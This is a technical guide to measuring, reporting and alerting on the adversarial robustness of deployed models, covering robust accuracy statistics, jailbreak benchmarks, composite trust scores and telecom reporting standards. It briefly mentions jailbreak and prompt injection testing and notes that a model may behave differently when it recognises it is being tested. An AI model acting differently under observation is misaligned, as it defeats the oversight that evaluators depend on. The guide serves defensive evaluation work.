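The summary "the assistant blocks 98% of attacks" is true of single attempts in this test. But most readers will take "attack" to mean one person's whole effort to get something harmful, and by that definition the attackers reached 30% of their goals.

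Writers also tend to give too narrow a range for the 2%. The 95% range would be 1.6% to 2.4% if all 5,000 attempts were independent, but attempts at the same goal tend to succeed or fail together, so the test provides less information than that range assumes. Even if the 100 successes were spread evenly over the 30 goals, the range would be about 1.4% to 2.6%, and it would be wider if a few goals accounted for most of the successes.

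The caveat about conversations matters because success rates in Cisco's tests were much higher in conversations than with single prompts for some models and much lower for others, so a writer can't tell readers whether to adjust a single-prompt figure up or down.

### The same result for different readers

An engineer, a service owner and an auditor have different decisions to make about the same 62%. Here is one wording for each:

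| Reader | Wording |
|---|---|
| Engineer | Version 5 scored 620/1,000 under AutoAttack at 8/255 with full access to the model (version 4: 630). Clean accuracy stayed at 940/1,000. The update made 30 images vulnerable and 20 resistant. Check whether the 30 have a class or lighting condition in common before the next training run. |
| Service owner | If an expert with full access to the model altered 1,000 photographs too slightly for a person to notice, the classifier would get about 620 right, compared with 940 normally. This is just above our minimum of 600 and not clearly different from last month. A stronger attack could do more damage. Please decide whether staff should check all decisions worth more than €500. |
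| Auditor | The testing team ran the frozen attack suite on version 5, using the same 1,000 images as last month, a budget of 8/255 and full access to the model. Result: 620 correct (95% interval 59% to 65%); required minimum: 600. The team kept the altered images and the logs, so another tester can repeat the count. Nobody has yet designed an attack specifically for this model. Decide whether this evidence is enough to accept the result. |

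All three explanations include the count, the denominator and the attacker. The service owner gets no confidence interval but learns that the margin is small. Leaving out the margin would simplify the message but would probably lead some owners to treat 62% as a comfortable pass.

### How people read percentages and uncertainty

Psychologists have tested several of these choices, though on other subjects. In *"A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow"*, Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005) asked pedestrians in five cities what such a forecast means. Forecasters mean that it rains on three out of ten days like tomorrow. A majority chose this meaning only in New York. In Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin and Milan, people preferred to think it would rain for 30% of the time. They understood the number but didn't know what it was a percentage of. Readers can misunderstand a robust accuracy of 62% in the same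 way, and most have far less experience with robust accuracy than with weather forecasts.

Counts help most when one percentage depends on another. In *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (1995), Gigerenzer and Hoffrage gave students problems such as working out how likely a disease is after a positive test. The students reasoned correctly in 16% of cases when the problem used probabilities and in 46% when it used counts of people. Working out how many of the answers flagged by a judging program are real successes is the same kind of problem. The earlier example with a true success rate of 1% is easy to follow in counts. Of 1,000 attacks, 10 succeed, and the judge flags 9 of them. It also flags 20 of the 990 failures, so 9 of the 29 flagged answers are real successes. The experiment is weaker evidence that "620 of 1,000" is clearer than "62%" when no second percentage is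 involved. Even with counts, more than half of the answers were wrong, so changing the format isn't enough.

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) found that numerical ranges reduced readers' trust in a figure only slightly, though some writers leave out uncertainty for fear of losing that trust. Vague verbal statements that the figure was uncertain reduced trust more. The paper reports five experiments on topics such as unemployment and migration, one of them on the BBC News website. Its results support writing "between 59% and 65%" instead of "approximately 62%".

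The evidence from these experiments applies less well to the other uncertainty in a robustness figure, which comes from attacks stronger than the one tested. The true unemployment rate can be higher or lower than the reported one, but a stronger attack can only lower robust accuracy, and by an unknown amount. The experiments also measured trust, while a service owner has to use the figure to make a decision. A writer can easily check an explanation by showing it to two or three intended readers and asking them how many photographs out of 1,000 the classifier gets right under attack, and what could make that number too high.

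### Grades and the detail they lose

With a grade, readers don't need to know what a good value is. ITU describes three kinds of scale. A binary scale ("trust" or "untrust") allows quick decisions but gives little basis for analysis. A coarse scale has a few levels, such as 0 to 5 or six phrases from "fully trust" to "fully distrust". A fine scale uses percentages or scores from 0 to 99, and ITU prefers this kind because it allows more accurate decisions.

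A fine scale is useful only if the test is precise enough. With 1,000 photographs, it shows a difference between 62% and 63% that may be due to chance. A coarse scale can exaggerate small changes and hide large ones. If each grade covers 20 percentage points, a fall from 79% to 61% leaves the grade unchanged, while a fall from 60% to 59% lowers it by one. The safest solution is to print the grade with the value and the limits of its band.

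ITU also warns that values are comparable only if the evaluation conditions were the same. Robustness is one of ITU's five principles of trust, and security is a factor in robustness, but none of ITU's six metrics measures security and none of their components involves an attack. Evaluators may add their own metrics, but one who uses only those six could rate a network highly without anyone having attacked it.

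### Composite trust scores

Some scores combine robustness with quite different qualities. *A Framework Quantifying Trustworthiness of Supervised Machine and Deep Learning Models* (Huertas Celdran, Kreischer and colleagues) converts 23 metrics to a scale from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) and averages them into scores for fairness, explainability, robustness and accountability. The trust score is the weighted average of those four scores. The weights are equal by default, but users can change them.

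The test case shows why such a score is attractive. It compares two models that detect cyberattacks on small connected devices. The more accurate model (87% compared with 85%) had a lower trust score (2.5 compared with 3.1) and a lower robustness score (2.5 compared with 3.5). Someone choosing by accuracy alone would have missed this, but the four separate scores would have shown it more clearly than the trust score did.

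The averages also don't always cover the same metrics, because the program skips any metric it can't calculate for a model. One model's fairness score therefore covered three metrics and the other's covered five. Robustness scores have the same problem when the models differ in type, because some robustness metrics work only for neural networks and others only for decision trees.

A composite score can rise even when robustness falls sharply. Suppose the developers of the invented classifier replace it with a smaller model and complete its missing documentation. In a scheme like this one, the smaller size raises the explainability score and the documents raise the accountability score. But robust accuracy falls from 62% to 35%, which lowers the robustness score from 4 to 2 if each point covers 20 percentage points.

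| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 3 | 3 |
| Explainability | 2 | 3 |
| Robustness | 4 | 2 |
| Accountability | 3 | 5 |
| Trust score, equal weights | 3.00 | 3.25 |
| Trust score, half the weight on robustness | 3.33 | 2.83 |

If the other three components share the remaining weight equally, the trust score rises whenever robustness has less than a third of the total weight. Whether the score rises or falls therefore depends on a weight that most readers will never see. Documentation can't stop an attack, so there is little reason to let it compensate for lost robustness. An operator who has to publish a composite score should print the robust accuracy beside it and set a separate minimum for robust accuracy.

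### AILuminate and its jailbreak benchmark

AILuminate is a set of public tests for chatbots from the nonprofit MLCommons. The first full version, described in *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), sends a chatbot prompts designed to produce harmful answers in 12 categories, such as violent crime, privacy and self-harm. A group of specialised language models judges the answers, and people check a small share of these judgements. The chatbot gets an overall grade and a grade for each category, on a five-level scale from Poor to Excellent. The overall grade is for people without technical knowledge, and the category grades let specialists look for weaknesses that matter in their own product.

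This is a better design than a composite of unrelated qualities, because every category measures resistance to harmful requests. The grades still need explaining, because readers could take "Very Good" as an absolute judgement, when in MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* it means that a system did somewhat better than a reference system. The tests also consist of single prompts, which Cisco criticises as understating the risk from persistent attackers. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge this limit and write that "no evaluation system can guarantee safety".

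An ordinary AILuminate grade mostly describes what happens when someone simply asks for something harmful. To measure resistance to deliberate attacks, MLCommons has published a draft jailbreak benchmark with the same hazard categories and grading method. For text systems, testers first send 1,200 prompts from a public AILuminate set as an ordinary user would, then apply widely known jailbreaks. MLCommons calls the difference between the two safety results the "resilience gap". It tested 39 models, and all of them did worse under attack.

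An explanation of the gap between a model's safety rates with and without attack should give both rates. Suppose one assistant answers safely 98% of the time normally and 88% under attack, while another falls from 80% to 75%. The second has the smaller gap but gives about twice as many unsafe answers under attack. A small gap may also mean only that the developers trained the model on the jailbreaks in the test, since MLCommons uses publicly known ones. Buyers can't use MLCommons's first results to choose a product, because MLCommons removed the systems' names.

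FAR.AI uses the cost of finding a jailbreak as its metric, which needs less interpretation than a grade. An explanation should give the lowest cost for any field as well as any overall figure, because an attacker can choose the field where the model is weakest. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that finding a jailbreak in Grok 4.5's weakest field cost $24.

### Explanations written by a language model

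An operator with many models may want a language model to turn each month's results into text. A program should produce most of the explanation by filling in a fixed template from the test records with the model version, the attacker, the counts, the direction, the range, the comparison and the requirement. A person should write the standard sentence on what the metric does not show, and the language model should not be able to shorten it. The language model can still, for example, adapt the wording for different readers or summarise which classes of image changed most. Fixed wording prevents readers from mistaking a new phrase for a new result.

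A program can check that every number in the text appears in the records or follows from them by a listed formula, but a sentence with correct numbers can still be wrong. For example, the attack success rate on the invented classifier rose from 310 of 940 images in version 4 to 320 of 940 in version 5. A language model might write that the rate "improved from 33.0% to 34.0%", although the classifier got worse. The program should therefore also calculate the direction of every change and compare it with words such as "improved" and "declined".

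A human reviewer needs to check for other errors. A language model may add a plausible cause ("because of the new training data") that nobody has investigated, or describe a failed attack as proof of safety. The reviewer should look for causes without evidence and for words such as "secure", "guaranteed" and "proven". Of these, only "proven" is ever justified, and only for a certificate. The language model should also receive only the metric values, not the text of the attacks, because a prompt injection in the test set could otherwise change the report.

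## Setting up periodic measurement and reports

A periodic report gives metric values on a fixed schedule. Readers use it mainly to see whether anything has changed since the last one, so the testers have to keep most conditions the same and record any that differ. For most deployed models, the procedure has seven steps:

1. Fix the scope. Record which system the report covers, the exact model version, the threat model and who will act on the result.
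2. Choose the metrics. For a classifier, robust accuracy with clean accuracy beside it is enough for the headline. For a language model, the equivalents are the attack success rates per attempt and per goal, with the share of harmless requests that the model refuses.
3. Run a frozen attack suite to compare the result with earlier months, and a refreshed one to see how the system fares against the best attacks now known.
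4. Set a date for the regular run, such as the first working day of each month, and keep to it even if nothing seems to have changed.
5. Add an unscheduled run when the model or the system around it changes, or when someone publishes an attack that fits the threat model.
6. Store the evidence.
7. Send the report to named people, with a date by which they have to decide something.

A model's name doesn't reliably identify its version, so monthly figures reported under one name may describe different models. Developers sometimes replace a file without renaming it, and a provider may update a rented model without changing its name. Testers can detect a replaced file by recording its hash, a short code that is computed from the file and changes whenever the file does. An operator who rents a model should use a dated version if the provider offers one.

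### Running the two suites side by side

The refreshed suite costs least if it consists of the frozen suite plus newer attacks, because the testers then need to try the new attacks only on the 620 photographs that survived the old ones. Suppose one new attack fools version 5 of the invented classifier on 12 of these, which leaves 608. After an update, the testers should run both suites on the previous version as well:

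| Photographs correct under attack | Version 4 | Version 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen suite | 630 | 620 |
| Refreshed suite | 612 | 608 |

Comparing only last month's 630 with this month's 608 gives a fall of 22 photographs. If the testers change the model first and then the suite, 10 of the 22 are due to the model and 12 to the new attack. If they change the suite first, 18 are due to the new attack and 4 to the model. Neither order is more correct, so the report should print all four results rather than a single split.

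When the testers replace an outdated frozen suite, they should run the old and new suites together for one month so that readers can connect the two series. If version 5 scores 620 under the old suite and 601 under the new one, readers should compare next month's score with 601.

The test photographs go out of date too. Each month the testers can add a small set of newly labelled photographs from recent traffic, but they should report the results on it separately, because mixing it into the original 1,000 would make the results no longer comparable with those of earlier months. They also have to keep the developers from training the model on the test photographs or on the altered versions of them.

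Some published attacks don't justify a full run. For example, an attack that uses stickers on real objects falls outside a budget of 8/255. If an attack does fit the threat model, the testers can first try it on 100 photographs drawn at random from the 620 survivors. If it succeeds on none of them, it would probably succeed on no more than about 18 of the 620 (at 95% confidence), and the full run can wait for the scheduled date. If it succeeds on 5, the best estimate is 31 of the 620. That would leave 589, below the required minimum of 600, so the full run becomes urgent.

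### Why tests run on a copy

Testers normally attack a copy of the deployed system. A PGD attack with 100 steps on 1,000 photographs needs 100,000 gradient calculations, which matches the number of images the invented classifier handles for customers in a month. White-box attacks also need gradients, which a live service doesn't provide. A successful attack on a live agent could delete real files or send real emails. Attack inputs in the live logs would also distort drift monitoring, and could end up in the training data if developers retrain the model on recent traffic.

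Test results from a copy apply to the live system only if the copy matches it. If the copy lacks a filter that the live system has, the test measures the model alone and may make the system look weaker than it is. It is more dangerous for the copy to have a filter that the live system lacks. For example, an operator might switch off a filter after customer complaints but leave it running in the copy, so that the monthly figure still includes its protection.

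Differences in prompts matter just as much for language models. If an operator changes the live prompt so that an assistant follows instructions in attached documents, tests on a copy with the old prompt would miss the new opportunity for prompt injection. Leaving safeguards out of the copy can also change a result greatly, as Anthropic's prompt injection tests of Claude Opus 5 showed.

Comparing hashes of the model, prompt and filter settings catches most of these differences. For an image classifier, the testers can also replay some attacks. With the service owner's permission, they send 50 of the 320 successful altered photographs to the live service and discard the answers. All 50 should fool it. If only 30 do, the live service is treating images differently, for example by compressing them first. The replay would miss a defence that reacts to long series of similar queries, because 50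 unrelated photographs wouldn't trigger it.

Even an exact copy of the software leaves out human reviewers and per-account request limits. The report should mention these if they exist.

### A filled-in report

The October report for the invented classifier could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date | Scheduled run on 1 October 2026. Next run: 2 November. |
| System | Version 5, live since 21 September, with no filter in front of it. Tested on a copy; 50 of 50 replayed attacks also worked on the live service. |
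| Test inputs | The same 1,000 labelled photographs as in September. |
| Attacker | Wants any wrong answer, has full access to the model, and can change every brightness value by up to 8 steps out of 255. |
| Without attack | 940 correct (version 4: 940). |
| Frozen suite | 620 correct, or 62% (version 4: 630). Higher is better. Range for similar photographs: 59% to 65%. |
| Requirement | At least 600 under the frozen suite. Met, but narrowly. |
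| Changes by photograph | 30 newly vulnerable, 20 newly resistant. The difference could be due to chance. |
| Refreshed suite | 608 correct (version 4: 612). Includes one attack published on 24 September. |
| Smaller changes | 800 correct when the attacker can change values by up to 4 steps. |
| Recent photographs | 200 from September: 186 correct without attack, 116 (58%) under the frozen suite. Range: 51% to 65%. |
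| Unscheduled runs | 18 September, before the release of version 5: 620 under the frozen suite. 25 September, after the new attack appeared: 608 under the refreshed suite. |
| Not tested | Larger changes such as cropping; an attack designed for this model; how often attackers try. |
| Decision | The service owner decides by 9 October whether staff should check all decisions worth more than €500. |
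| Evidence | Run 2026-10, kept by the testing team. |

The scheduled run produced the same totals as the two unscheduled ones, 620 and 608. Because the random settings are fixed, different totals would have pointed to an unrecorded change. Only the row on recent photographs is new. Robust accuracy is four percentage points lower on these photographs than on the original set, but with only 200 of them this isn't clear evidence of drift. A larger sample would help, but somebody has to label every photograph by hand.

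The report has the same rows every month, so readers can easily see if an unfavourable result has been left out. It omits details of the attacks so that nobody can use a forwarded copy as instructions. Readers who need those details can get them from the testing team.

The stored evidence should allow another tester to repeat the count without help. It includes the model file, the attack code with its settings and random seeds, the model's prediction for each photograph before and under attack, and the altered photographs. Without the individual predictions, nobody could later work out that 30 photographs had become vulnerable and 20 resistant. Uncompressed, 1,000 altered photographs take up only about 3 megabytes at CIFAR size and about 150 megabytes at the usual ImageNet size.

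Testers have to save the altered photographs without lossy compression, which can erase the small changes that fooled the model. Attack programs also use fractional brightness values, and rounding these to whole numbers can undo a successful attack, so testers should count the results after reloading the saved files. For a language model, they should keep the full answers so that they can re-score them later with a better judge. They also need to restrict access to all these records, because anyone who obtains the successful jailbreaks could use them as attacks.

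### How often to test

There is no accepted answer to how often a deployed model should be monitored. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller et al., 2026, NIST AI 800-4) lists the right cadence as an open question, along with whether the calendar, events or both should determine it. The choice of methods is also unsettled. Practitioners asked which metrics from pre-release tests carry over to monitoring, and how to balance automated tests with attacks by people.

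Rao and colleagues drew on three workshops in April and May 2025 and a review of 87 papers. They put total attendance at more than 250, although the figures they list for the three workshops (33, 26 and 157) add up to 216. The two smaller workshops were by invitation only. Nobody recorded the workshops, so two reviewers sorted the participants' statements from notes and shared documents. The paper is a useful record of what practitioners find difficult, with a focus on generative AI. It doesn't compare testing schedules, so it gives no basis for choosing a monthly test over a weekly one.

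Rao and colleagues treat security problems such as unclear channels for reporting incidents as common to all kinds of monitoring. The one barrier they name as specific to security monitoring is that an AI system may behave differently when someone is monitoring it. This is another reason to make the test copy of a language model realistic. If the model can recognise a test from an empty mailbox or an obviously fake company name, it may refuse injected instructions that it would follow in real use. An ordinary image classifier does not have this problem.

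Cost and delay can be estimated even without an accepted standard. If changes happen at random times and tests run every T days and take r days, a harmful change goes undetected for T/2 + r days on average and T + r days at most. This assumes that the first test after the change reveals it. Suppose a full run on the invented classifier costs €400 in computing and staff time and takes a day, and a typical year brings six updates and four relevant new attacks:

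| Schedule | Runs per year | Cost per year | Average delay, known change | Average delay, unnoticed change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 12 | €4,800 | 16 days | 16 days |
| After events only | 10 | €4,000 | 1 day | 38 days, with no maximum |
| Both | 22 | €8,800 | 1 day | 13 days |

Event-driven testing costs slightly less than monthly testing here and is much faster for known changes, which are updates or published attacks that the testers hear about. But an unnoticed change, which could be drift or a setting that an engineer changed without telling the testers, stays hidden until some other event prompts a run.

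Adding event-driven runs to the monthly ones costs €4,000 a year. If ten updates or new attacks trigger a run each year, and each run gives results about 15 days earlier, that is 150 days of earlier warning at €27 a day. But most of these events probably won't weaken the model much. If only two do, the useful gain is 30 days at €133 a day. Whether this is worth paying depends on how much damage an attacker could do in a day.

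Operators can test their own updates before release, so that customers never use an untested version. This is the strongest argument for event-driven testing, and a monthly schedule can't guarantee it. Event-driven testing also requires work that the table leaves out. Somebody has to follow research on new attacks, and every team that changes the system has to inform the testers. Participants in the NIST workshops complained that it is hard to keep up with suppliers' rapid releases.

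With weekly releases, a full run before each one would cost €20,800 a year. A short run on 200 photographs would cost about a fifth as much. Its margin of error is about seven percentage points, so it would detect a drop from 62% to 40% but could easily miss a drop to 58%. The full monthly run would still be needed to detect smaller drops.

### A detailed design for telecom networks

Telecom operators often run models from several suppliers in one network and need comparable reports on all of them. *Trust Related Management of Artificial Intelligence or Machine Learning Pipelines* (2023), Nokia's US patent application 2023/0040284, describes an unusually detailed way to organise this reporting. The application is a proposal and doesn't show that anyone uses the method.

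In this design, a program called an AI Trust Engine manages the requirements for a whole part of the network. Each pipeline, the chain from data collection through training to the model in use, has its own program called an AI Trust Manager, which often comes from the supplier. The Engine specifies what to measure, where and when, and the Manager does the measuring, so suppliers don't have to reveal how their models work.

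The two programs exchange these messages. The last column adapts each one to the invented classifier:

| Message from the Engine | Contents in the application | For the invented classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Capability request | Asks which metrics, methods and events a pipeline supports | The Manager lists clean accuracy, robust accuracy at two budgets, and both attack suites |
| Configuration | Selects methods and sets the conditions for events, such as a limit on missing values | An event occurs if fewer than 600 photographs survive the frozen suite |
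| Measurement job | Lists pipelines and metrics, with a schedule and an optional frequency | Both suites on version 5, on the first working day of each month |
| Report request | Lists the metrics, with start and end times for periodic reports | An auditor gets the results from January to October |
| Report subscription | Lists the metrics, with an optional filter | Engineers get every new result |
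| Event subscription | Requests a notification whenever a configured event occurs | The service owner gets a message if the result is below 600 |

The Manager confirms or rejects each configuration and measurement job. It can also report a pipeline's status, such as "in test", "failed" or "degraded". If a job has a schedule but no frequency, the Manager measures only once, at the start of the scheduled time. The order of the messages is flexible. In a fairness example, the Engine requests a report first and changes the configuration only if the current values don't meet the requirement.

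The design's most useful feature is that it separates measuring from reporting, so one measurement job can supply different kinds of reports to the auditor, the engineers and the service owner. This matters for adversarial robustness because every additional attack run costs money. Nokia's application gives a similar reason for letting the Engine control the measurements: metrics that require stress tests may be expensive.

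An event subscription doesn't make up for infrequent measurement. A program can count missing values in live data continuously and send a notification within seconds, but recorded robust accuracy changes only when somebody runs the attacks. If the attacks run monthly, the service owner could wait a month to be notified of a change.

The measurement job also has no separate fields for the attack suite, the budget or the test set, all of which an attack test needs. It identifies the pipeline, its phase, the metrics and the timing. An operator who adapted the design would have to add the missing fields or include the information in the metric's name, as in "robust accuracy, frozen suite 3, 8/255, test set A".

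### When a service stops relying on a predictor

Nokia's application illustrates the design with a model that predicts the speed or delay of a phone's connection. Another program, the edge cloud orchestrator, uses the prediction to decide whether an app should run on the phone or on a nearby server. If the equipment that supplies one of the model's inputs becomes faulty, more of that input's values go missing and the predictions may become inaccurate.

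The orchestrator can detect this by regularly requesting robustness metrics or by subscribing to events. It can then ignore the predictions and switch to a method that reacts only to current conditions. Because it no longer has advance warning of a slow connection, it also uses more cautious limits when deciding where to run an app.

Here the report goes directly to the program that depends on the model, so the response doesn't have to wait for a manager to read it. A service that uses the invented classifier could likewise send valuable decisions to staff whenever the latest attack test result falls below the minimum. The comparison is limited because the orchestrator can detect missing values as inputs arrive and return to the predictor once the values reappear, whereas an adversarial photograph may look normal. A low test result shows that the classifier is vulnerable, but not which of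 today's photographs are attacks.

### From missing data to adversarial robustness

The robustness metrics Nokia's application lists for these reports concern missing data and drift. They include the pattern of missing values, error measures such as the mean absolute error, and three measures of how far apart two distributions are. One of these, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions' shares in each category. If 70% of the training photographs show daylight and 30% night, but live traffic is split evenly, the distance is (0.2 + 0.2)/2 = 0.2. None of the listed metrics involves an attack, although the application's background section describes attacks on deployed models and mentions empirical robustness.

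A sibling application, *Trust Related Management of Artificial Intelligence or Machine Learning Pipelines in Relation to Adversarial Robustness* (EP 4430536) by Ali-Tolppa and Subramanya, applies the same exchange between two programs to adversarial robustness, using messages that carry robustness parameters.

Nokia also took the idea to 3GPP, which develops technical standards for mobile networks. In April 2023, Nokia, Intel and NEC submitted *pCR 28.908 Evaluation for AI/ML trustworthiness* (2023), a proposed text for TR 28.908, 3GPP's study on managing machine learning in these networks. It suggests three numerical indicators for fairness but only one for robustness, the missingness ratio. This is the percentage of missing values in the training data, so a table with 1,000 rows, 20 columns and 400 empty cells has a ratio of 2%. Photographs normally have no missing pixels, so the invented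 classifier's training data would have a perfect ratio of 0% whether the classifier's robust accuracy was 62% or zero.

The 3GPP proposal includes adversarial robustness as a possible type of assessment and suggests testing models on adversarial samples, but it names no metric. Each result would have three fields, for the type of trustworthiness, the metric and the score. For the invented classifier, these could be "adversarial robustness", "robust accuracy" and 0.62. If one supplier tested at 2/255 and another at 8/255, their entries would look directly comparable. The proposal also provides for a common measure that combines several aspects of trustworthiness, which could hide a fall in robustness, as other composite scores can.

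The proposal anticipated that such fields would go into TS 28.105, the specification for managing machine learning in mobile networks. Version 19.3.0 of that specification appeared in October 2025 as ETSI's *5G; Management and orchestration; Artificial Intelligence/ Machine Learning (AI/ML) management* (2025). None of the headings in its use cases for training, testing, emulation and deployment mentions trustworthiness or robustness. The closest are "Handling errors in data and ML decisions" and "Training data statistics", and several others concern performance indicators. The specification may still define robustness fields without giving them a heading, so an operator should ask suppliers which ones they support. The contract should also require suppliers to report the attack suite, the budget and the test set with every score.

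## Setting thresholds and alert rules

A threshold is a limit, set in advance, that triggers a report when a metric passes it. Some thresholds, such as the invented classifier's minimum of 600 correct photographs, come from a requirement and mark the point where the service becomes unacceptable. Others come from past variation and mark the point where chance no longer explains the difference from earlier results.

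An operator can calculate the minimum robust accuracy from the cost of errors. Suppose the service could face 50 adversarial photographs a month, each wrong answer costs €200, and the company can absorb losses of €4,000 a month. It can afford 20 wrong answers out of 50, so robust accuracy has to be at least 60%. This calculation is too optimistic if attackers can choose their photographs, because they will pick ones that are easy to alter successfully.

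A required minimum does not detect a decline that stops above it. If robust accuracy fell from 75% to 62%, the classifier could still meet its minimum, although something had clearly gone wrong. A limit based on past variation would catch that fall, but it would never trigger an alert for a classifier that had scored a steady 50% since its release, even if 50% was below the minimum. Most operators therefore need both kinds of limit. They should also check that the metric can reach each one, which is not true of the bounds of 0 and 1 that IBM lists for its score.

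Limits based on past variation also miss a slow decline if testers update the baseline after every report. Suppose an alert requires a fall of three points from the previous month, and robust accuracy starts at 62% and falls by one point a month. After a year it is 50%, and no alert has been triggered. With the baseline fixed at 62%, the alert is triggered in the third month. The baseline should therefore change only when a named person approves a new one, and the next report should also give the old value.

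A limit based on past variation won't work for the refreshed suite, because adding an attack can lower the score of an unchanged model. A minimum score makes sense for both suites. The invented operator applies its minimum only to the frozen suite. Applying it to the refreshed suite too, where version 5 scored 608, would be safer because real attackers can use new methods.

### How often an alert is false

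If testers use new photographs for each test, the results vary even when the model stays the same. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats test questions as a random sample from a much larger population. The standard error, which is the typical size of the resulting chance variation, is then

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

where p is the share of correct answers and n the number of questions. With a true robust accuracy of 62% and 1,000 fresh photographs, it is √(0.62 × 0.38 / 1,000) = 0.015, or about 1.5 percentage points. About 95% of results fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true value, which gives the range of 59% to 65% in the October report. An alert at or below 59% is therefore false in about 2.5% of reports on an unchanged model.

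At that rate, the chance of at least one false alert in a year of monthly reports is 1 − 0.975¹², or about 26%. With ten independent metrics, it is 1 − 0.975¹²⁰, or about 95%. Metrics from the same attack run are rarely independent, since robust accuracy and adversarial accuracy both depend on the same 620 photographs, so the real chance for ten metrics would be between 26% and 95%.

Real declines may also be rare. Suppose robust accuracy falls by three points once every two years, and the developers always repair it before the next test. Over 20 years there are 240 monthly reports, ten of which follow a real fall. About five of these ten trigger an alert, because a true value of exactly 59% gives a result at or below the 59% limit half the time. About six of the other 230 reports trigger an alert by chance. Fewer than half of the alerts then reflect a real fall, and the people who receive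 them may stop taking them seriously.

Stricter limits reduce false alerts but make real declines harder to detect. For ten metrics, a false-alarm rate of 0.25% each keeps the chance of any false alert at about 2.5% per report, but it lowers the limit for robust accuracy to 57.7%. If true robust accuracy fell to 59%, the measured value would cross that limit in only one report in five. It is usually better to set alerts on two or three important metrics and list the others in the periodic report without alerts.

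Another option is to alert only after two crossings in a row. The table shows the average number of reports until an alert under each rule, with 1,000 fresh photographs per report and a limit of 59%.

| True robust accuracy | Chance that one report crosses | One crossing needed | Two in a row needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62% (no change) | 2.5% | 40 reports | 1,640 reports |
| 60% | 26% | 4 | 19 |
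| 59% | 50% | 2 | 6 |
| 57% | 90% | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| 55% | 99% | 1.0 | 2.0 |

Waiting for a second crossing almost eliminates false alerts. However, it delays the detection of a large fall by a month, which could be harmful, and a fall to 59% takes half a year on average to detect instead of two months. Testers can avoid most of the delay by testing another 1,000 fresh photographs immediately after the first crossing, if they have enough labelled ones.

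Reusing the same 1,000 photographs, attacks and random settings prevents these false alarms. The remaining uncertainty is whether a fall would also appear on other photographs.

### How many photographs a test needs

With 1,000 fresh photographs, a fall of three points has only a 50% chance of triggering an alert at the next test. The number needed for an 80% chance, which statisticians call 80% power, is approximately

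n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) / d²

where d is the fall to detect. The value 1.96 keeps the false-alarm rate at 2.5%, and 0.84 provides the 80% power. For a fall of three points from 62%, this gives 7.84 × 0.2356 / 0.0009, or about 2,050 photographs. The smaller standard error also moves the alert limit up to 59.9%.

The required number of photographs rises quickly for smaller changes. Detecting a fall of 1.5 points takes about 8,200 photographs, while 1,000 are enough for a fall of 4.3 points. The formula assumes that the baseline is known, for example from many earlier tests. If the baseline comes from a single test on different photographs, each of the two tests needs about 4,100 photographs to detect a three-point fall.

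Published comparisons often don't account for noise. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes a Python library for analysing language-model tests, a gap of two points on a few thousand items is often within the noise. The library takes a table with one row per test item, calculates confidence intervals and runs significance tests, with a correction for comparing many models at once. Testers who have stored the result for each item can use it without rerunning the tests.

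### Comparing versions on the same photographs

Suppose an old version of the classifier gets 620 of 1,000 photographs right under attack, and a new version gets 590 right in a separate sample of 1,000. The standard error of the difference is √(0.62 × 0.38 / 1,000 + 0.59 × 0.41 / 1,000), or 2.2 percentage points, so the three-point difference is about 1.4 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large in about 17% of comparisons, so the evidence of a real change is weak.

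If both versions faced the same photographs, testers can compare them one by one:

| | New version correct | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version correct | 575 | 45 |
| Old version wrong | 15 | 365 |

The 940 photographs on which both versions gave the same result say nothing about which version is more robust. The other 60 do. If the versions were equally robust, each of the 60 would be as likely to be a loss as a gain, so there should be about 30 of each. McNemar's test measures how far the actual split is from an even one:

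z = (45 − 15) / √(45 + 15) = 3.9

The totals are the same as before, but a split this uneven would occur by chance only about once in 10,000 comparisons, so the evidence is much stronger.

The explanation is that some photographs are much easier to attack than others. With separate samples, the new version may have done worse only because its sample contained more of the easy ones. With the same photographs, that cannot happen. Miller expresses this with a formula for the paired standard error:

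SE(paired) = √( SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 · SE_A · SE_B · r )

Here r is the correlation between the two sets of results. It is 0.88 in this example, which reduces the standard error from 2.2 to 0.8 points. In Miller's invented comparisons of two different language models, r ranges from 0.37 to 0.64. Two versions of one classifier usually share more weaknesses, so pairing should help more.

The same net loss can also be weak evidence in a paired comparison. If the new version lost 200 photographs and gained 170, the total would still fall from 620 to 590, but z would be only 30/√370, or 1.6. A useful rule for the frozen photographs is therefore to alert when the net loss exceeds 1.96 × √(losses + gains). With 60 changed photographs, that means a net loss of at least 16.

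Robustness may have changed even when the result is below this limit. Version 5 lost 30 photographs and gained 20 compared with version 4, so z is 1.4. The best estimate is a fall of one point, but the 95% range runs from a fall of 2.4 points to a rise of 0.4. Testers who want to report "no important change" should decide beforehand how large a fall would matter. If they choose two points, they can't report this for version 5, because a fall of 2.4 points is still plausible.

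Testers also need fresh photographs, because old ones can't reveal drift. They can still make a paired comparison by attacking both versions of the model on the same fresh set. This doubles the computing time but requires no additional labelling.

### Test items that are not independent

All these calculations assume that the photographs are independent. Ten photographs of the same parcel provide less information than photographs of ten different parcels, because an attack that works on one photograph of a parcel will probably work on the others. When photographs are clustered like this, the standard error is larger than the simple formula gives. On one reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller measured a clustered standard error three times the simple one.

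Ignoring clusters can change a conclusion. In another of Miller's invented examples, two models differ by 2.7 points on 2,500 mathematics questions. The simple standard error of the difference is about 1.3 points, so the gap looks significant. But the test consists of 250 questions translated into several languages. The correct standard error is therefore 1.7 points, and the gap could be due to chance.

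Attack tests on language models usually contain many attempts at each goal, so they have the same problem. If the true standard error is three times the assumed one, an alert that should be false in 2.5% of reports is false in about 26% of them. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. Underestimates of that size would raise the false-alarm rate from 2.5% to between 12% and 22%. Testers can avoid this by calculating the standard error from results per goal, or by resampling whole goals instead of single attempts.

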